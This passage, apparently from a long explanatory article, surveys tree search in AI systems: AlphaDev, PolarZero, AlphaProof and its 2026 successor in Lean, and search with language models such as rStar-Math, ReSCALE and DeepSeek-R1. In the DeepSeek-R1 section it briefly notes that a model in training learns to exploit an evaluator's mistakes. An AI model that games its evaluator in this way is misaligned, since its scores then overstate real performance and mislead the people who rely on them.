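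### Sorting routines and error-correcting codes

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, applied the same approach to short sorting routines written in assembly code, the processor's instructions. The state is the program so far and the contents of memory after running it on test sequences. A move appends one instruction. The reward depends on how many items end up in the right place and on the program's length or measured speed.

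AlphaDev's sorting routine for three items had 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five had 42 instead of 46. A routine for any sequence of up to five items shrank from 115 instructions to 63. Programmers added the new routines to a widely used C++ library, where they sort very short sequences up to 70% faster and sequences of more than 250,000 items about 1.7% faster. AlphaDev's developers also ran a search that makes random edits to whole programs. In the worst case it examined 31 trillion programs, compared with 12 million for AlphaDev. The comparison covers the whole system, so the difference may come from the network as much as from the tree search. Within weeks, the programmer Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster routine for three items.

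Hong and colleagues compare PolarZero, which designs a component of polar codes, with a more informative set of baselines. The program fills in a 16×16 matrix of zeros and ones from the bottom row upward, and each move places a one in a chosen column of the current row. It earns 10 points for each row that meets the error-correction requirement and a final reward that rises steeply as the decoding work falls. Each move subtracts 0.1 points, which cut the average attempt from about 240 moves to 60. The figures below are the numbers of additions and comparisons needed for decoding.

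| Method | Starting from an empty matrix | With the bottom rows fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 2,120 | 1,360 |
| PolarZero | 1,624 | 1,308 |
| Handcrafted design | 1,580 | – |

Starting from an empty matrix, PolarZero clearly beat random search in a similar time, roughly 105 hours against 112, but did not beat the handcrafted design. It achieved the 17% gain only when it started with rows from a known good matrix. Random choices starting from the same rows improved by 14% on the handcrafted design, which its designers had not optimised for this decoder. PolarZero also trained on several sizes in a single run, and its best matrices for sizes 13 and 15 were slightly worse than those from random search.

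### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics already has a checker, Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Mathematicians usually write the steps as tactics, short commands that transform the statement still to be proved. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, treats proving a statement as a game. The state is the list of open goals, and a move is a tactic, which Lean carries out or rejects. The program wins when no goals remain.

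A tactic can be any line of text, including a formula the program has to invent, so AlphaProof cannot list all its possible moves. Instead, a language model samples tactics and estimates how far each state is from a finished proof. The search then selects among these tactics with PUCT, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). As in AlphaTensor, each move subtracts one point, which favours short proofs.

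Some tactics split a goal into several goals that all need proofs. For example, using induction to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² leaves two goals: the formula holds for n = 0, and if it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1. AlphaProof adds a special node to its tree for these splits, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The node receives the value of its hardest goal, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on an explanation by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the system's developers.

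Suppose one tactic leaves a single goal that should take six more steps, and another leaves two goals that should take two and nine. Averaging the two goals gives 5.5 and favours the split, while taking the harder one gives nine and favours the single goal. Taking the harder one is the minimax rule again. The player chooses the tactic, as on the player's own turn in chess, and the split is treated like the turn of an opponent who always picks the hardest goal.

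AlphaProof's language model first learned to imitate steps in Mathlib, a large library of human-written Lean proofs. Mathlib is still small by the standards of language models, so Google DeepMind had a version of its Gemini model translate about a million more problems from ordinary language into Lean (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). AlphaProof spent weeks trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements. The language model trained on each verified proof and could then solve harder problems.

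Bad translations are still usable for training. If Gemini turns a true theorem into a false statement, a disproof verified by Lean is as sound a training example as a proof. But Lean checks only that a proof is valid for the formal statement, not that the statement means the same as the original problem. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand.

### Training on variants of one problem

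For a hard problem, AlphaProof also trains during the attempt. It generates many variations of the problem, such as special cases or weaker claims, tries to prove or disprove them, and learns from the proofs it finds until it can prove the original. Like the random tensors in AlphaTensor, these variations provide successes near a target that the program cannot yet reach.

Before the technical details were public, Rute (2024) offered a conjecture about why this might work so well, in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum. Independent attempts at a proof share no information. A tree search does somewhat better because attempts share their opening steps, but something learned in one branch still does not help in another. Training changes the network, which changes the choices in every branch.

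At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

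The systems did not follow the contest's time limits. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no score for the language model without search, or for the search without the extra training, so the medal-level result does not show how much the tree search contributed.

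BFS-Prover uses best-first search, the closest simpler alternative to Monte Carlo tree search. It keeps a list of unfinished proofs and always extends the one whose steps are most probable under the language model. Unlike AlphaProof, it needs no value estimates or visit counts.

### Tree search in the mathematics of 2026

In 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus proved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It uses tree search as one tool among several. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of conjectures about integer sequences, describes how it works. The system keeps a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files that are valid except for marked gaps. It picks a sketch with a bandit formula from the same family as PUCT, and a Gemini model revises the sketch in response to Lean's error messages. The model can pass a single gap to AlphaProof, which searches for a proof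 step by step. A shared store keeps the answers so that AlphaProof need not try the same gap twice. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* shows that, in the proof of Erdős problem 125, the model divided the work into six subgoals and called AlphaProof on some of them.

The developers tested how much this machinery mattered by giving the nine problems to a basic agent, a language model that writes a proof, reads Lean's response and tries again. It solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. This is the most direct evidence available on tree search in research mathematics, and it suggests that the search saved money but wasn't necessary. However, the team chose these nine problems after the full system had solved them. The full system had attempted 353 Erdős problems, and the test doesn't show whether the basic agent would have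 solved any of the others.

Several groups have followed the simpler design. The agent in *OEIS Open* has only a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports its remaining budget. Spending in the main run was capped at $50 per conjecture. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares its prover, h1, with the basic Nexus agent on six Erdős problems. In h1, one language model writes proofs and another reviews failed attempts and redirects the next attempt. Every h1 attempt at problem 125 exceeded Lean's time limit, so the cost comparison excludes that problem.

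Less is reported about other systems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that have produced Lean proofs for open Erdős problems. One, Harmonic's Aristotle, combines a language model with Monte Carlo tree search and informal reasoning, and it reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. The other, AxiomProver, also proved Fel's conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but the paper's summary does not specify whether it uses tree search. On the 2025 Putnam competition for university students, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems, and Seed-Prover 1.5, which trains a language model to use Lean as a tool, solved 11. These systems use different language models and budgets, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the search method.

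*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) contrasts provers that build a proof line by line through tree search with agents that write a whole proof and then revise it. The whole-proof agents are among the leading provers. One reason may be that a capable language model can plan many steps before it writes any Lean, so a step-by-step search adds less.

Some newer work keeps the search tree but changes its nodes and scores. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, each node is a partial proof, and a language-model agent, instead of a numerical rule such as PUCT, reads the candidates and chooses which strategy to pursue next. A second agent tries to carry out that strategy in Lean.

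## Tree search with language models

Most tasks given to language models have no automatic checker like Lean. When a model solves a word problem in ordinary text, nothing checks its individual steps, and outside training nothing checks its answer either. To run an AlphaZero-style search on such text, researchers first have to decide what counts as a move, how to value an unfinished answer, and how much computation to spend on each simulation.

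### Moves, values and costs in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so the simplest choice of move is a single token. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches that use these probabilities as a guide, much as AlphaZero uses its priors. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, an answer can contain thousands, and most single tokens don't affect whether the answer is right.

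Most systems search over moves longer than a single token. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) treats a line of text as a move. The model samples several lines at each position, and the search considers only those, as in Sampled MuZero. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) also allows a move to be a fixed number of tokens. Longer moves make the tree shallower, but there are far more possible sentences than tokens, so a small sample can easily miss the right one.

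Two sampled sentences may also make the same point in different words, and the search then divides its visits between duplicates. Mahila and Maurya (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested a method that merges duplicates. It reached candidate answers quickly, but merging permanently discarded unexplored paths. The search then ran out of positions to extend and could not improve, no matter how much of its budget remained.

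The value of an unfinished answer can come from several sources. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists tests that run at the end, such as unit tests for a program, and two kinds of trained evaluator. An outcome reward model scores complete answers, and a process reward model scores each step. Some systems ask the language model to grade its own work.

Much depends on the evaluator. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. An evaluator checks every step, and the model rewrites the ones it rejects.

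| Evaluator's accuracy | Steps written per answer | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| no evaluator | 10 | 11% |
| 60% | 18 | 21% |
| 90% | 14 | 76% |
| 100% | 12.5 | 100% |

The 60% evaluator is useless, because two independent answers take 20 steps and include a correct one 20% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends tree search only with a reward model that is at least 90% accurate. Wei and colleagues report that more search with a poor evaluator can even lower accuracy, because the search finds the answers that the evaluator overrates.

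Each simulation also takes a lot of computation. AlphaZero needs one network pass per position, but a language model needs one for every token, so eight candidate sentences of 30 tokens take 240 passes through a model with billions of parameters. The evaluator adds more. Wei and colleagues estimate the number of operations as twice the parameters times the tokens. By that estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens, and a 72-billion-parameter evaluator needs 144 trillion to read them. They warn that published comparisons often mix up these amounts of computation.

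### rStar-Math

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), built at Microsoft Research Asia, is one of the most complete AlphaZero-style systems for text. It solves mathematical problems with two small language models. A policy model with up to 7 billion parameters writes the steps, and a 7-billion-parameter process preference model scores them.

A move is one reasoning step, which the policy model writes as a Python comment followed by code that carries out the step. The system runs this code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards the candidate if it fails. This removes some mistakes with little computation, although code can run without errors and still be wrong. The search then uses the UCT rule to choose among the remaining candidates.

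To produce training data, the team ran 16 simulations on each of 747,000 problems with known answers, sampling eight candidates per step. Each simulation adds 1 to the score of every step on its path if it ends in the correct answer and subtracts 1 if it ends in a wrong one. The sign is the same for every step on the path because there is no opponent.

After only 16 simulations, these averages are too noisy to rank two good steps. Guan and colleagues therefore use them only to tell good steps from bad ones. At each point in a solution they take the two steps with the highest averages that led to correct answers and the two with the lowest that led to wrong ones. The preference model learns to give the good step the higher score r, by minimising

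−log σ(r_good − r_bad), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The loss is 0.51 if the model scores the good step 0.5 and the bad one 0.1, and 0.91 if the scores are swapped. Apart from the scale, σ is the Elo formula applied to steps instead of players.

Training took four rounds. The 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to start alone, so a 236-billion-parameter model wrote the first round's solutions. In each later round, the latest policy model searched for solutions again, using the preference model from the third round on. The team then trained the base model afresh on the two best correct solutions to each problem. For problems that stayed unsolved in the last round, it raised the number of simulations to 64 and then 128. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 90%, and among Olympiad-level problems from 21% to 81%. The team inspected 20 of the remaining problems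 and found that 19 were labeled with wrong answers.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the 2024 AIME, an American exam for strong school students. The AIME had 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

| Round | MATH, one answer | MATH, with search | AIME, one answer | AIME, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 58.8 | – | 0.0 | – |
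| 1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 10.0 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 75.8 | 87.0 | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 78.4 | 89.4 | 26.7 | 50.0 |

Most of the benefit of search came from the preference model. When Guan and colleagues kept the first-round policy and replaced only the first preference model with the last one, the score with search rose from 75.2% to 87.0% on MATH and from 10.0% to 43.3% on the AIME.

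Search also produced better training data than sampling did. The base model scored 78.4% on MATH after training on solutions from the search. When the team instead trained it on correct solutions that the third-round policy had written without search, it scored 72.4% with randomly chosen solutions and 73.4% with the best of 32 according to an outcome reward model. The search was allowed more computation on hard problems, which may explain part of the difference.

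### Search against repeated sampling

The simplest alternative to tree search is best-of-N, which samples many complete answers and lets an evaluator choose one. In Guan and colleagues' test with the final policy model, best-of-N with an outcome reward model solved 82.6% of MATH problems and 26.7% of AIME problems, compared with 89.4% and 50.0% for tree search. Both methods produced the same number of complete solutions, eight per problem on MATH and 16 on the AIME. But tree search samples 32 candidates at every step and discards most of them. It generated about 5,500 tokens per finished solution on MATH and 15,700 on the AIME, or roughly 250,000 per AIME problem. The two methods also used different evaluators, so the test does not isolate the effect of tree search.

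Ugadiarov and colleagues report token counts for both methods. They used Llama2-7B, an older and weaker model, with the same value network for search and sampling. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and in Game24 the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Their search method, ReSCALE, replaces AlphaZero's selection rule at the root with the Gumbel sampling and sequential halving that Danihelka and colleagues introduced.

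| Method | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Game24 tokens | Game24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 3,500 | 53.4% | 2,500 | 54.1% |
| AlphaZero search, small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% |
| AlphaZero search, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% |
| AlphaZero search, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE, large | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% |

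Search is clearly better on Game24 and ahead by under three points on GSM8K, and it uses fewer tokens on both. Game24 suits search because one bad early step can make 24 unreachable, and a tree lets the program return to that step without starting over.

With a large search budget, however, AlphaZero's search did worse than with a medium one on both tasks. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that it spent most of its visits on a few actions it favoured early, then chose the most-visited one. Sequential halving removed the decline. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing sequential halving from ReSCALE lowered the score by 4.7 points.

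### DeepSeek's attempt and its alternative

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an attempt to build an AlphaZero-style loop for a large language model and explains why the company gave it up. The developers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, searched over those steps using a pre-trained value model, trained both models on the answers the search found, and then repeated the process.

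The DeepSeek-R1 developers describe two obstacles to training with tree search. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so they capped the number of extensions at each node, and the search then got stuck on mediocre lines. They also could not train a value model, which guides every step of the search, to judge single steps well enough for each round to improve on the last. They had similar trouble with process reward models. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step is correct, and a model in training learns to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. The developers report no scores for the tree search attempt, and they add that their failures do not prove that the approach cannot work.

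The method that succeeded scores only complete answers. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program compares each final result with the known one. Training then makes the better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This resembles the self-play stage of the 2016 AlphaGo, which used a type of training that had proved weaker than Expert Iteration in Hex. The method raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's language model from 15.6% to 77.9%.

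The model's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work, abandon failed attempts and try other approaches within a single answer. The finished DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of a set of competition problems from 2024, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. It used fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which had no such training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 of its answers barely helped, although together they used more tokens than DeepSeek-R1.

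The results of this kind of training depended heavily on the starting model. In the developers' early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gains on the AIME, but models with 32 billion or more did. A model that almost never answers correctly learns nothing from rewards for whole answers.

### Search around the model and inside it

In its long answers, DeepSeek-R1 does a kind of search that nobody designed. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind had earlier trained a model to write out a search, and had also run an ordinary tree search around the same model (*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, 2024). They worked with board games, where engines can provide accurate values.

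Their model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned only from text records of games. Given a position and a move, it writes the next position, the legal moves and an estimated chance of winning for each. In external search, a separate program runs AlphaZero's search and gets all of this from the model, so the search needs no game engine. Like MuZero, this method searches with a learned model, but it represents positions as readable text. If the output breaks the required format, the program gives that node a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids it.

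| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| none | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

Each doubling of the number of simulations between 100 and 2,000 added about 50 rating points, roughly half the average gain per doubling in Braun's chess program. The absolute ratings are rough because the scale comes from Stockfish's ratings in fast games, and the searching versions are too slow to play at that speed.

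Internal search needs no outside program. Schultz and colleagues wrote minimax trees out as text, with engine values for the positions, and trained the model to produce such a tree in a single answer. The model lists the most promising moves, writes the position after each one, evaluates the replies, and passes the values back up. In one example, its first estimate favoured the wrong move, but the written search found the only winning one, a capture on g6. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and its rating rose with the size of the tree. The team stopped the games used for the ratings once one side had a decisive advantage, so the ratings are not strictly comparable with those of external search.

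A trained model can thus carry out a search by itself, at least a shallow one in games with good engines. Ordinary conversation has no engine like Stockfish to label examples, and Schultz and colleagues say that how to design value functions for conversation is an open question.

### Training on search trees in 2026

Some newer methods combine the tree with training on whole answers. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses the tree to find rare good answers. Independently written answers all start from the beginning, and a limited number of them may include no successful ones. The method instead picks the point in an existing answer where a value network estimates the most room for improvement, and has the model write a new continuation from there.

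Simple averaging over the resulting tree would distort training. If three continuations share a beginning, it counts the text after the branch three times, so the method gives each continuation a weight of one third. With 15 extra continuations per branching point, the relative error of the training signal was 0.49 without these weights and about 0.12 with them. Choosing branching points based on earlier results brings back some bias, which the method limits but does not remove.

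With the same number of sampled answers, the method beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on all four language models tested, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points in average accuracy. The models answered without search in these tests. The method uses the tree only to choose where to collect examples, and unlike AlphaZero's network, the model does not learn to imitate visit counts.

Lu and colleagues list several related methods, such as TreeRL and TreeRPO, that use branches to evaluate individual steps. If six of eight continuations succeed after one step and two of eight after another, training can favour the first step without a learned evaluator. This avoids one of the obstacles DeepSeek met, though the extra continuations require more computation.

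### Leading systems and the case for each approach

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, outsiders suspected that they used tree search. François Chollet, quoted on Willison's weblog, speculated that o3 searches over chains of reasoning in a way not too different from AlphaZero. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argued that search happens only during reinforcement learning and that the model uses no tree when it answers. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed the accuracy of a single answer and of a majority vote over 64 answers, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* points out that such voting does not require a tree. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's researchers reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad using general-purpose reinforcement learning instead of formal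 verification tools. These accounts favour learned reasoning over tree search, but only DeepSeek has described trying both directly.

Results for models with 7 billion parameters allow a rough comparison. All of them come from the 2024 AIME.

| Starting model and training | One answer | Many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math, reinforcement learning on whole answers | 22.3% | – |
| Qwen2-Math, solutions from rStar-Math's search | 16.7% | 43.3% (search, 16 solutions) |
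| Qwen2.5-Math, solutions from rStar-Math's search | 26.7% | 50.0% (search, 16 solutions) |
| Qwen, answers written by DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% | 83.3% (majority vote of 64) |

Reinforcement learning gave the better single answer for the same Qwen2-Math model, but search with a good evaluator nearly doubled that score. The model that imitated DeepSeek-R1 beat both with a single answer and no evaluator. It had learned from 800,000 examples written by a far larger model, whereas rStar-Math used a large model only in its first round.

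One argument for learned reasoning is that a model can build on its own failed attempts, whereas each branch of a search tree is generated without access to the others. Learned reasoning also needs no fixed definition of a step and can use more computation on hard problems. A better way of choosing among DeepSeek-R1's answers has limited room to improve its AIME results, since a majority vote solved 26 of the 30 problems and at least one of 64 answers was right on 27.

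Search has the advantage when answers can be checked reliably but correct ones are rare. rStar-Math found correct solutions to thousands of hard problems that its policy model usually failed, and those solutions became training data. Wei and colleagues find the largest gains in mathematics and programming, often 10 to 40% over a single answer, and only marginal gains in open-ended writing. DeepSeek-AI notes that long reasoning can still get stuck on a wrong path, and that majority voting or Monte Carlo tree search could complement it.
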